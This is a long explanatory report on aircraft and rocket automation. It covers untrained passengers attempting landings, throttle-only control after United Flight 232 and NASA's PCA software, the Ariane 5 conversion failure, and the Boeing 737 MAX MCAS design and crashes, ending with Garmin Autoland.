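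Every student took control and tried to return to the airport, but none managed to contact air traffic control. One woman remembered the emergency frequency from the video but could not work out how to dial it while flying. An airline expert warned in Anchorage Daily News' *Think you could land a plane in an emergency* (2023) that even people who find the radio may fail to get help, because beginners often keep the transmit button pressed after speaking and cannot hear the reply.

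Students who had watched the video were more likely to use the throttle, but no more likely to survive. Auer concluded that non-pilots were unlikely to survive such an emergency. Students who crashed hit the ground at an average of 113 knots, against 75 for the survivors. The gap is partly due to Auer counting any impact at 90 knots or more as fatal, but throttle errors also contributed, since all those who crashed had misused the throttle or left it alone.

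The Washington Post's *Think you can land a plane* describes a smaller trial at the University of North Dakota in 2023, which used a simulator modelled on the Airbus A320. The flight began level at 20,000 feet, with calm winds and cloud down to 1,000 feet. Instructors played a controller and another pilot, and gave a good deal of guidance.

| Participants | Survived | What happened |
|---|---|---|
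| Four novices | 1 | Two stalled, one missed the runway and lost control, one rolled off the runway into a field |
| One recreational pilot of single-engine aircraft | 1 | Landed with guidance |
| One former airline pilot | 1 | Landed, after checking fuel, weather and landing weight |

Two of the four novices disengaged the autopilot early and lost control at altitude. The University of North Dakota's *Confessions of a flight simulator pilot* adds that all four tended to climb. An instructor attributed this to beginners seeing the ground as the danger.

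The recreational pilot, who is the closest match to White, left the autopilot on until he was a few miles from the runway and flew by hand for only about two minutes. One of the instructors had not expected him to do so well. His landing suggests that a private pilot can manage the last part of an airliner's approach if he has automation and advice for the rest, but it does not show that he could have flown the whole descent by hand.

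Six people are too few to give a useful success rate. One survivor out of four is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 81 per cent, and two out of two with a rate as low as 16 per cent. No one in either trial faced real danger. Fear would probably have made most of them fly worse, though it might have kept Auer's students from diving and climbing so steeply.

### The missing count of attempts

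Most people hear about a takeover because it succeeded. Ten publicised rescues could come from 12 attempts, a success rate of 83 per cent, or from 200, a rate of 5 per cent. Without the number of attempts, readers cannot work out the success rate from the stories.

Accident records do not show how often non-pilots succeed when they have to land an aircraft. Auer cites an Australian review that found 98 cases of pilot incapacitation between 1975 and 2006, ten of them fatal accidents. A non-pilot landed the aircraft in only one of the 98 cases, and the pilot, who had suffered a minor heart attack, was able to help occasionally. One in 98 is not the success rate, because many of the passengers probably never had to touch the controls. The most common cause of incapacitation was stomach trouble, usually from food poisoning, and most of those flights did not crash.

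Auer also searched the NTSB's accident database and found only one case in twenty years of a non-pilot taking over. In 1998 the pilot of a Cessna 172 collapsed five minutes after leaving Muncie, Indiana, and his 81-year-old passenger called for help on the radio. A pilot in another light aircraft found the Cessna, flew alongside and taught the passenger to climb, descend and turn. The passenger made three practice approaches and landed on the fourth. The nosewheel collapsed, but he was unhurt.

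The landing might not have entered an accident database if the nosewheel had held. The Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 278045*, which covers Harrison's undamaged Caravan, relies on news, social media or unofficial sources, so official records can miss successes that the press reports.

When a passenger takes over from the pilot and crashes, the attempt can go unrecorded. Many light aircraft carry no voice recorder, so investigators may establish that the pilot had a heart attack without learning whether a passenger tried to land. Investigators know about the attendant on the Helios flight largely because a fighter pilot saw him and a recorder captured his voice.

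The bias affects estimates of how often people succeed more than conclusions about what is possible. White's well-documented landing proves that a pilot of single-engine aircraft can land a King Air with coaching in good weather. Wikipedia's *Talk-down aircraft landing* says there is no record of an unqualified person landing a large airliner by following radioed instructions. But few people can have had the chance to try, because an airliner's two pilots very rarely both become unable to fly.

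## United Airlines Flight 232 and the autopilot built in response

On 19 July 1989, the controls of a United Airlines DC-10 stopped working. Unlike a private pilot in a strange cockpit, the crew knew their aircraft, and the captain had flown the type for 7,190 hours.

Flight 232 was cruising on autopilot at 37,000 feet between Denver and Chicago when the fan disk of its tail engine burst. A fatigue crack had been growing in the disk for most of its 17 years in service. The NTSB found that fragments cut the lines of two of the three hydraulic systems. The burst also tore away parts of the third, whose pumps were mounted on that engine. The DC-10's ailerons, elevators and rudders move only under hydraulic power, and about a minute later they had stopped responding. The manufacturer Douglas, the FAA and United had all thought the loss of all three systems too unlikely to need a procedure.

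### Steering with the engines

The aircraft began a descending turn to the right. The captain reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings started to level.

Steering with uneven engine power is called differential thrust. If the right engine pushes harder than the left, the nose swings left. Because the wings sweep back, the right wing then meets the air more squarely and produces more lift, so the aircraft rolls left and turns. In *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* (1997), Burcham, Burken and colleagues measured this effect on the MD-11, the DC-10's successor. Setting the throttles 10° apart produced a thrust difference of about 20,000 pounds and an average roll rate of 1.5° per second. The engines took about a second to respond, and the roll lagged behind the swing of the nose.

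United's maintenance staff, reached by radio, could tell the crew nothing new. About 13 minutes after the failure, a DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger came to the cockpit. "We don't have any controls," the captain told him, and soon put him in charge of the throttles. The instructor needed both hands because the damaged aircraft kept turning right, and holding the wings level took about twice as much thrust on the right as on the left.

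He had never flown this way, but he knew from landing without flaps that he would have to control the descent with power. The closest exercise in the crew's own training was the loss of two hydraulic systems, which leaves a third to move the control surfaces.

Other crews had already improvised with engine thrust. In 1977 the tail of a Delta Lockheed L-1011 jammed and forced the nose up. The captain cut power on the wing engines and set the tail engine to full power. That engine sits high on the aircraft, so its thrust pushed the nose down, and he landed safely with the help of his remaining controls. In 1985 a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 lost all its hydraulics and most of its fin. Its crew used the throttles to keep it flying for more than half an hour before it hit a mountain, killing more than 520 people.

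### The phugoid

Height is harder than heading to control with thrust. When the tail surfaces cannot move, an aircraft settles near its trim speed, the speed at which lift balances weight. Adding power makes it climb but has little lasting effect on its speed.

A gust or a change of power starts a slow oscillation about the trim speed, called the phugoid. As the aircraft slows, it loses lift and descends. It gains speed in the descent, which adds lift, so it climbs and slows again. Pilots rarely notice the phugoid in normal flight because small elevator movements stop it.

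A simple model gives the period. Let V be the trim speed, u a small excess over it, and h the height above the middle of the swing. If thrust cancels drag, the aircraft's total energy stays constant, so

Vu + gh = 0

Lift grows with the square of speed, so the excess u raises it by a fraction 2u/V of the weight. The upward acceleration is therefore

h'' = 2gu/V = −(2g²/V²)h

This is the equation of a pendulum making small swings, with a period of √2·πV/g, where V is the aircraft's true airspeed. At 9,000 feet, an indicated airspeed of 215 knots corresponds to a true airspeed of about 245 knots, which gives a period of 57 seconds. The NTSB put Flight 232's period at about 60 seconds. Using the indicated airspeed in the formula would give 50 seconds.

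The same equations show why a mild phugoid is dangerous near the ground. The greatest vertical speed is √2 times the greatest change in airspeed. If the airspeed varies by 10 knots either side of trim, the aircraft alternately climbs and sinks at up to 1,400 feet per minute, on top of its steady descent towards the runway.

Pilots can damp the phugoid with thrust if they add power as the nose starts down and reduce it as the nose starts up, without waiting for an error in height. Pilots in the tracking experiments responded to sluggish controls in the same way, but they saw the results much sooner. The NTSB estimated that a manoeuvre flown with thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect. A correction that arrives half a cycle late, after 25 or 30 seconds, makes the swing larger. The crew also had to keep the two engines at different settings throughout to stop the aircraft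 rolling.

### The crash and the attempts to repeat it

Controllers intended Flight 232 to land on a 9,000-foot runway at Sioux City, Iowa. The crew instead ended up aligned with a closed runway of about 6,600 feet, and the captain continued the approach because the aircraft was so hard to turn left.

Over the last 20 seconds, the aircraft averaged 215 knots and sank at 1,620 feet per minute. With seconds left, the captain told the instructor to close the throttles. "I can't pull 'em off or we'll lose it," the instructor answered, because the uneven thrust was holding the wings up. About 100 feet above the ground, the nose pitched down and the right wing dropped. The wing tip struck first, and the aircraft broke up and burned, 44 minutes after the engine failure. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived and 112 died, including one whom the NTSB counted as injured because the death came 31 days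 after the crash.

The NTSB then had DC-10 captains, instructors and test pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator, which engineers had checked against data from the flight recorder. The pilots could control any one of touchdown point, direction, speed, attitude or rate of descent, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB decided that airlines could not usefully train crews for such a landing. It concluded that the damaged aircraft "could not have been successfully landed on a runway" and that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

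Douglas still passed on some of what the simulator pilots had learned, in a letter to DC-10 operators in April 1990. It recommended using short, sharp bursts of power to damp the phugoid, and moving fuel between the wings until both engines could run at the same setting, which would leave the pilot free to concentrate on pitch. It also warned that below about 100 feet, where the air flows differently close to the ground, the nose tends to drop.

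### NASA puts a computer on the throttles

According to NASA, Bill Burcham, an engineer at its Dryden Flight Research Center in California, first sketched a computerised version on an airline napkin on the way to a meeting in St Louis. The idea became the propulsion-controlled aircraft system, or PCA.

NASA first studied how well pilots could manage by hand. In simulators and in flight, on aircraft from light twins to the Boeing 747, pilots could always keep rough control, staying within a few degrees of the intended path and direction. Landing safely on a runway was extremely difficult in every aircraft.

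The version for the MD-11 kept the autopilot's existing knobs. The pilot dialled in a flight-path angle, such as 2° down, and a track over the ground. Those are outer-loop commands, and an ordinary autopilot would meet them by moving the control surfaces. PCA replaced that inner loop with one that used the two engines under the wings. Leaving out its limits and some smaller terms, the control law was

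P = k₁(γc − γ) + k₂∫(γc − γ)dt − k₃q

R = k₄(φc − φ) − k₅p − k₆r

P is the thrust change made on both engines together. It depends on the gap between the commanded path angle γc and the actual angle γ, on how long that gap has lasted, and on the pitch rate q. The pitch-rate term damps the phugoid, as a pilot does by cutting power when the nose starts to rise.

R is the difference in thrust that rolls the aircraft. The computer turned an error in track into a commanded bank angle φc of up to 20° and compared it with the actual bank φ. It used the roll rate p and yaw rate r to damp the Dutch roll, the combined swinging and rocking described earlier for the DC-8. The left engine received P + R and the right engine P − R.

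McDonnell Douglas, the MD-11's maker, predicted in an early study that such a system would raise the phugoid's damping ratio from 0.02 to 0.55. Each swing would then be less than 2 per cent as large as the one before, instead of about 88 per cent.

### Manual control against computer control

The system was tested first on an F-15 fighter, in flights in April 1993 that included landings. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick reported that the NASA test pilot Gordon Fullerton landed an MD-11 with the system on 29 August 1995.

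On the first MD-11 landing, the aircraft began to sink too fast about 30 feet up, so the safety pilot pulled slightly on the elevator control. On the second, a rising current of warm air tipped the aircraft to 8° of bank at 100 feet, but the computer levelled it and landed it smoothly on the centreline without the safety pilot's help. Later that year, Fullerton connected the system to the airport's instrument landing beams and touched down at about one foot per second. He said this was as gently as he could have landed with normal controls.

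| MD-11 | Pilots moving the throttles | Computer setting the thrust |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-path angle | Swings of at least 3° either way, in very smooth air | Generally within 0.5° of the command, in light turbulence |
| Direction | Bank usually within a few degrees while holding a heading | Track generally within 0.5° of the command |
| Approach and landing | In 1992, one low approach of four that might have suited a landing | Three landings without normal controls, sinking at about 1 to 5.5 feet per second |

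The top two rows of manual results come from demonstration flights for visiting pilots, who had practised in a simulator and then flew with the throttles for a few minutes before switching the computer on. One pilot called manual control "next to impossible".

Flight 232 hit the ground sinking at about 27 feet per second. The MD-11 had an easier task because its structure was intact, its flaps were out and it made the August landings at about 175 knots. The system never landed an aircraft as badly damaged as Flight 232's DC-10, though Burcham and colleagues tested harder conditions separately. With the rudders offset by 1.5° to imitate Flight 232's pull to one side, the system flew a well-aligned approach down to 200 feet. With all three hydraulic systems off, it flew normally for 25 minutes, but only at altitude.

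Pilots had to adapt to the computer as well. It responded so slowly to changes of track that a NASA pilot new to it abandoned his first two approaches in turbulence, one of them 200 feet to the side of the runway. By the third he had begun to allow for the delay and reached the runway near its centreline. Connecting the system to the landing beams largely removed this problem, because the computer could correct small errors at once.

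### What had to change for each aircraft

The principle carried over from the F-15 to the MD-11, but much of the engineering did not. The MD-11's wing engines hang nearly ten feet below its centre of gravity, so adding thrust from them raises the nose, while adding thrust from the high tail engine lowers it. The positions of the air intakes relative to the exhausts had a marked effect on control of the F-15 but only a small effect on the MD-11.

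The first control law for the MD-11 worked in a simplified simulation but performed poorly in a more realistic one, mainly because real engines respond slowly near idle and much faster at higher power. The engineers built a better model and redesigned the control law. After the first flights they changed the gains again, which cut the time for a 5° change of track from 22 seconds to 17.

The MD-11 needed no new hardware, but it needed new software from Honeywell and Pratt & Whitney. Honeywell had to delete other functions from the flight computer to make room. Pratt & Whitney's engine controllers normally let the flight computer adjust the power setting by only 5 per cent, so the company changed them to accept commands over the full range. When the engineers fitted the second modified controller, the system failed to switch on in flight. Two controllers took longer than one to establish contact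 with the flight computer, and the software allowed only half a second. The engineers raised the limit to 2.5 seconds.

In flight, PCA coped with some errors in the engineers' predictions. The simulator had predicted that the aircraft would speed up with the hydraulics off, as the ailerons floated upwards. The aircraft slowed down instead, and PCA still held the commanded path because it responded to what the aircraft was doing. However, its gains stayed where the engineers had set them, so it did not adapt to damage.

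NASA later patented a version that Tech Briefs describes as needing no changes to an aircraft's engine hardware or software, but no airline is known to have put PCA into service. The FAA ordered that DC-10s be fitted with a valve that shuts off the hydraulic lines in the tail if fluid starts to escape, which preserves some control of the ailerons and stabiliser. The MD-11 had the same protection, so the failure that inspired PCA became less likely to leave a crew with only the throttles.

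### Baghdad, 2003

On 22 November 2003, a missile hit a DHL Airbus A300 freighter at about 8,000 feet as it climbed away from Baghdad. The missile struck the left wing just inboard of the aileron, according to AIN's *DHL crew saves A300B4 after SAM hit takeoff* (2007). All three hydraulic systems drained and the wing caught fire, but both engines kept running.

In *Story emerges of how DHL crew controlled stricken A300 to a landing*, Learmount describes how the three-man crew tried different thrust settings until the aircraft was in a shallow descent at 270 to 290 knots. The captain, Eric Gennotte, then had the landing gear lowered, although they were flying faster than the normal limit for it. The aircraft steadied at about 215 knots. Lowering the gear also slowed the MD-11 in NASA's tests, partly because the extra drag required more thrust from the low-slung engines, and that thrust raised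 the nose.

The flight engineer, Mario Rofail, kept the left engine supplied with fuel while the damaged wing leaked. The first officer, Steeve Michielsen, found the way back to a long, straight approach, and the aircraft swung up and down as they flew it. Gennotte touched down with the nose up and at a moderate rate of descent. With no rudder or steering, the aircraft veered off the runway into sand, where reverse thrust stopped it. All three men got out.

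Pilots can therefore land a large jet using only its throttles, without PCA. The NTSB's conclusion concerned a DC-10 that had lost an engine as well as its hydraulics and pulled constantly to one side, so this landing does not contradict it. One landing also does not make the method reliable, given the crashes at Sioux City and in Japan. Defense Daily's *System enables safe landings with total failure of normal flight controls* reported that the attack had renewed interest in NASA's software, about a decade after its development.

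### Finding a method and carrying it out

Les Abend, a retired airline captain, asks in *Replacing Airline Pilots With AI* whether AI could match the ingenuity of the Flight 232 crew. The autopilot on that flight could not have, however well its engineers had tuned it. It steered by moving control surfaces that had lost hydraulic power, and it was not designed to correct heading errors by varying thrust between the engines. The captain thought of using thrust this way within minutes because he understood that the engines could turn the aircraft as well as push it forward.

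Once people had worked out how to control an aircraft with engine thrust alone, a computer could do it far more precisely. It measured the pitch rate continuously and made small, well-timed thrust changes on both engines, while a pilot had to judge the timing by eye and keep the wings level at the same time. The crew's advantage was in working out what to do, and NASA's engineers needed several years to turn that into software that could land an aircraft.

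The software's performance also depended on what its designers had programmed it to correct first. In one simulator test, the engineers switched PCA on with the MD-11 banked at 80° and climbing slightly. The computer prioritised the flight path, so it ran both engines up to full power while the aircraft was still banked at 60°. The aircraft took 57 seconds to return to level flight. Burcham and colleagues suggested levelling the wings first.

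## Software reused on a different vehicle: Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX

The half-second limit that stopped NASA's thrust-control software from switching on in the MD-11 did no harm, because the engineers discovered it on a test flight with the normal controls still working. Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner, each used a system that had worked acceptably on an earlier vehicle. Engineers discovered a similar hidden assumption in Ariane 5's system only after the rocket broke up on its first flight, and in the 737 MAX's only after two crashes that killed 346 people.

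### A program left over from Ariane 4

Ariane 5 carried two inertial reference units, each with gyroscopes, accelerometers and a computer that calculated the rocket's attitude and velocity. The active unit sent these figures to the main computer, which steered by swivelling the engine nozzles. The other unit ran alongside as a backup. According to the official inquiry's report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, Lübeck et al., 1996), both were practically the same as the units on Ariane 4, particularly in their software.

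Before launch, each unit has to align itself, using gravity to find the vertical and the Earth's rotation to find north. The calculation assumes that the rocket is standing still, so its results mean nothing after lift-off. Ariane 4's engineers still let the calculation run into the flight so that if controllers halted the countdown in its last few seconds, they could restart it without a fresh alignment. Realigning took 45 minutes or more and might use up a short launch window. The program ran for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, long enough for the ground equipment to regain full control. Controllers used this feature once, in 1989.

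Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature. Its engineers kept it so that the two rockets could share software. Lions and colleagues presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change a program that worked well.

### The flight of 4 June 1996

The times below count from the command to ignite the main engine.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The units enter flight mode, and the alignment program has 50 seconds left to run |
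| About 7 s | Lift-off |
| 36.7 s | The backup unit shuts down |
| 0.05 s later | The active unit shuts down |
| 39 s | The rocket breaks up |
| 47 s | The alignment program would have stopped |

The alignment program calculated the rocket's horizontal bias, which depends on its horizontal velocity. It then converted the result from a 64-bit floating-point number, which can hold enormous values, to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the bias became too large to convert. The programmers had not written code to handle an error in this conversion, so the unit followed its general rule for errors and reported a fault, saved a record of what had happened and shut down its processor.

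The backup unit could not take over because it was running the same software on the same motion and had failed a moment earlier. The active unit then sent a diagnostic pattern to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and commanded a large correction for a change of attitude that had not happened. The nozzles swung to their limits, and the rocket turned until it met the air at more than 20° from its normal angle. The air loads pulled the boosters away from the main stage, which triggered the self-destruct system.

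The fault that destroyed Ariane 5 was in the data passed between two computers. Like the steering program's gains, this data ties a control system to its vehicle. As far as anyone knows, the gains were right for Ariane 5, and retuning them would not have saved the rocket.

### Why nobody protected the conversion

The programmers had found seven variables that might cause this kind of error and added protection to four. Protecting all seven would have used more computing time, and the designers wanted to keep the unit's computer below 80 per cent of its capacity. They left the other three unprotected because they believed these were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

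They were right about the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose path kept the value safely below the limit over the first 40 seconds of flight. As a rough illustration, if the bias were proportional to horizontal velocity and both rockets gained velocity steadily, the bias on Ariane 4 would have reached little more than a quarter of the limit by the time the alignment program stopped.

The reasoning did not hold for Ariane 5, which reused the unit. Lions and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against flight-path data. The project's partners had agreed to leave the rocket's flight path out of the unit's specification. It also omitted the limits that the programmers' choices had imposed, so an engineer comparing the specification with the planned flight would have seen no conflict.

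Testing could still have caught the error. Engineers rigorously tested whether the unit could withstand the flight environment, but they never tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and flight path. They could have done this on the ground by feeding in simulated acceleration signals and turning the unit on a table. In simulations of the whole flight, they replaced both units with software models. They had planned to include the real units but decided against it in 1992, partly because the units were already considered qualified and partly because the test signals would not be precise enough. Lions and colleagues accepted these reasons as technically valid but thought it risky to rely on earlier use on Ariane 4. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software with the real flight path, and it failed in the same way.

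Shutting down the processor after an error had also made sense under the older assumption that failures are random. If a component fails at random in one unit, the identical backup unit can take over. A design error affects both units at once, so on Ariane 5 this rule shut down two working computers. Lions and colleagues recommended that the units keep sending their best available data after an error, and that the alignment program stop at lift-off. They also wanted engineers to search all the flight software for unstated assumptions about the values it would receive.

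### From a tanker to an airliner

The 737 MAX has a system called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It works only while a pilot is flying by hand, so it is not an autopilot in the usual sense. A wing stalls and loses much of its lift if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, becomes too large. At high angles, MCAS tilts the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

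Boeing had already put MCAS on the KC-46, a US Air Force tanker based on the 767. According to Air Force Magazine, the tanker needed it because its balance shifts as it redistributes and offloads fuel. Boeing used MCAS on the 737 MAX because the aircraft's larger engines, in a new position, changed how it handled near a stall. Boeing had to satisfy the FAA's handling rules and wanted the MAX to fly like earlier 737s.

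| | KC-46 tanker | 737 MAX before the crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Angle-of-attack sensors used | Two, with their readings compared | One, alternating between left and right from flight to flight |
| Trigger | High angle of attack, at high speed | High angle of attack with the flaps up, at high or low speed |
| Authority over the stabiliser | Limited, and easier for a pilot to counteract | Up to 2.5° each time |
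| Repeated activation | Moved the stabiliser only once per activation | Reset and acted again if the reading stayed high |
| Effect of pulling back on the controls | Switched MCAS off | Did not switch MCAS off |

Most of this comparison comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff based the report on interviews and internal company documents. Quartz quoted an Air Force procurement chief as saying that on the tanker, "when the pilot grabs the stick, the pilot is completely in control".

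The airliner's version of MCAS originally activated only at a high angle of attack during a strong manoeuvre, which the aircraft detected from its acceleration. A faulty angle sensor therefore could not have triggered it in steady flight. It could also move the stabiliser by only 0.6°. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the aircraft, test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near a stall at low speed. Boeing then extended MCAS to low speeds, dropped the requirement for a strong manoeuvre, and raised the stabiliser limit to 2.5°.

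The larger movement made aerodynamic sense, because at half the speed the stabiliser must move about four times as far to have the same effect. But the change also removed the need for a second condition, and a false reading could now move the stabiliser four times as far.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team of regulators from several countries, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) that Boeing did not update its safety assessment of MCAS to cover the low-speed version, because the company considered high speed the critical case. Boeing's engineers had not regarded MCAS as new, partly because it was already flying on the tanker.

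Ariane 5's engineers reused old code in conditions that its original programmers had ruled out, and they could have avoided the failure by deleting it. Boeing reused an idea from a tanker but changed the safeguards. Copying the tanker's version more faithfully would probably have made the 737 MAX safer, since comparing two sensors or letting pilots override the system with the control column would have protected against a single false reading.

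### A sensor that had not changed

The angle-of-attack sensors are mounted on the outside of the nose, where birds and airport equipment can hit them. The House committee cites a Bloomberg count of at least 140 cases of such damage on US aircraft since the early 1990s. The MAX used the same sensors as the previous 737, which helped the danger go unnoticed. When a manufacturer modifies an approved aircraft, regulators look mainly at the changes and whatever those changes affect. The sensors fell outside that focus because MCAS used their readings but did not affect them. A false reading that had previously produced misleading warnings and displays could now also cause MCAS to move the tail.

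Boeing's analysis of sensor failures looked only at the case it considered worst, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave false readings. Boeing already classed that combination as catastrophic, so adding MCAS could not worsen its rating, and nobody revised the analysis. The failure of one sensor alone was considered less severe but was more likely, and it led to both crashes.

The safety assessment also used a number taken from another context. The target probability for a hazardous MCAS failure was one in ten million. To meet it, Boeing multiplied the chance of the failure by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a less common part of its flight envelope at the time. This would allow a system failure rate as high as one in ten thousand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing flight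 tests and was not intended for this kind of calculation.

In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to a single faulty sensor. The following June, after a test pilot found MCAS working against his attempts to trim, another engineer asked what would happen if the angle reading was wrong. A colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. At a meeting a week later, participants decided that the system did not need redesigning.

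### From one false reading to a dive

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, an angle-of-attack sensor gave readings that were far too high.

On the Lion Air flight, the faulty sensor first caused the control column to shake, which warns of a stall, and the displays to show false speeds and altitudes. MCAS could not act until the crew retracted the flaps. It then tilted the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27° per second, a rate that covers 2.5° in about nine seconds. A pilot could stop and reverse the movement with the electric trim switches, but the sensor still showed a high angle, so MCAS reset and tilted the stabiliser again.

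Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the movement as a runaway stabiliser, a familiar fault in which the trim motor runs without a command, and would respond correctly within four seconds. By then, the stabiliser would have moved only a little over 1°. Boeing also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, because it expected the crew to retrim the aircraft after each one.

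The four seconds came from FAA instructions to test pilots, who allow one second to recognise a fault and three more before responding. Test pilots know which fault is coming, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review could find no studies supporting the figure for ordinary flights. It pointed to the experiment described earlier, in which Boeing 747 pilots took considerably longer to respond even to emergencies they expected. In Boeing's own simulator session in 2012, one pilot dealt with the fault in about four seconds, while another took more than ten and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA.

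Boeing's simulator tests also did not include the other warnings that a bad sensor would cause. The Ethiopian crew would have faced a shaking control column, unreliable speed and altitude readings and a loud recorded voice warning "Don't sink", according to HeraldNet. Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, said that nobody had evaluated this scenario in the simulator. A crew has to decide which warning to deal with first, and the procedure for false airspeed does not stop a moving stabiliser.

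The correct procedure could also leave the crew with a stabiliser that was hard to move. Two switches cut electrical power to the stabiliser's motor, which stops MCAS. But if the crew use them before returning the aircraft to trim, they must move the stabiliser back by turning a wheel by hand. This takes more force the faster the aircraft is flying and the further the stabiliser has moved.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight. Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that the control column became too heavy to move after two activations with no pilot response, so the Lion Air pilots must have countered most of the activations. They kept correcting the aircraft's attitude without removing the cause. The simulator experiments showed the same separation between control and diagnosis. On the Ethiopian flight, MCAS activated four times.

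### What the pilots had been told

Most MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had designed the aircraft so that pilots of the previous 737 would need no more than level B training, which requires no simulator. At a meeting in 2013, Boeing employees worried that describing MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact", so they decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to the speed trim system, which already moved the stabiliser automatically on earlier 737s. That description was technically accurate. Boeing has also pointed out that it told regulators about MCAS by name and sometimes called it new.

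On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to remove the system from the flight manual. He wrote that it operated only "WAY outside of the normal operating envelope". The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, had approved MCAS without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

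The omission made diagnosis harder. Indonesian investigators thought that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its movements for those of the speed trim system, although MCAS moves the stabiliser faster. Pilots of older 737s were used to seeing the stabiliser move by itself, so they could be slower to recognise a new fault. Some crews also lacked another clue. Boeing had intended every MAX to show a message when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the message worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

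Boeing's first bulletin after the Lion Air crash did not mention MCAS, but a message to airlines on 10 November 2018 did. The Ethiopian crash happened four months later, so telling airlines that the system existed was not enough to prevent a second accident. The timing does not show how much the Ethiopian pilots had learned about MCAS or whether they had a chance to practise.

### The redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019. In a preliminary summary of its review, the FAA (2020) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue, followed by the repeated commands MCAS issued after resetting. Boeing changed MCAS to use both sensors, as the tanker's version did.

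The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) found the new design safe enough for the aircraft to return to service. The board's members, who did not normally work on certifying the MAX, checked the software, procedures and training. Simulator testing had raised another possible danger, a failure in the processor or memory of the flight control computer, and Boeing added monitors to detect it. Boeing also revised the emergency checklists. Pilots now had to complete computer lessons and a session in a full flight simulator, and the board wanted pilots of every 737 model to receive extra training on the trim system. Four of the board's eight recommendations for later action remained open. One of these, which needed a longer-term solution from Boeing, was to give the airspeed disagreement alert a suitable priority so that crews could decide what to do first.

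### Human errors and the limits of software

One could argue that neither failure reveals a weakness in automation, because people made the important mistakes. Ariane's engineers left the conversion unprotected, chose the shutdown rule and omitted the test. Boeing's engineers designed MCAS to rely on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. Better engineering would have prevented both failures without software that could learn or adapt.

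This is a good argument against blaming the software, but software and pilots still differ. Ariane's unit detected an error but could not recognise that the failed calculation had become useless at lift-off, which anyone who understood its purpose would have known. MCAS likewise could not check its reading against the second sensor, which contradicted it, because nobody had programmed it to do so. The engineers had to foresee such situations, and reuse made this harder because the software's success on the earlier vehicle gave them less reason to check.

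A person would not necessarily have saved either vehicle. Ariane broke up a little over two seconds after losing its guidance. People in the tracking experiments generally needed two to five seconds to adjust to a change in the controls, even when they were expecting one.

Unlike Ariane 5, the MAX had pilots, and Boeing relied on them to handle a false activation of MCAS. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as saying that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed. The NTSB also examined an earlier Lion Air flight on which MCAS activated but the crew landed safely. Each of the three crews responded differently, and none responded as assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often pilots would succeed, but they show that a crew could survive the emergency and that even qualified crews could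 not be relied on to do so.

Boeing also reused its assumptions about pilots. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, it assumed crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading as expected on earlier aircraft, and never formally checked whether this still held once the same reading could also move the stabiliser.

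## Automation designed to move between aircraft: Autoland, retrofit systems and a fighter simulation

The engineers behind Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX moved a system to a new vehicle without finding everything in it that depended on the old one. Those dependencies are easier to find if engineers plan for the move and build the automation in layers. The upper layer makes decisions, such as which runway to use or what height to fly, and issues them as commands that mean the same thing in any aircraft. The lower layer turns those commands into movements of one aircraft's controls, and engineers rebuild it for each type. This extends the division between outer and inner loops to decisions that a pilot would normally make.

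Garmin Autoland takes over and lands a light aircraft or small business jet in an emergency, usually because the pilot has collapsed. The FAA first certified it in May 2020. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft of more than 15 models carried the system, and that it had landed one of them in a real emergency.

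### From activation to a stopped aircraft

A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does nothing for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). It then picks an airport based on factors that include weather, terrain, the approach, the runway and whether the airport suits the aircraft, according to Garmin, as quoted by Sweeney and Ali in *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). On the way, Autoland broadcasts its position and intentions on the emergency frequency and the airport's frequency. Near the airport it lowers the flaps and landing gear. After touchdown it brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

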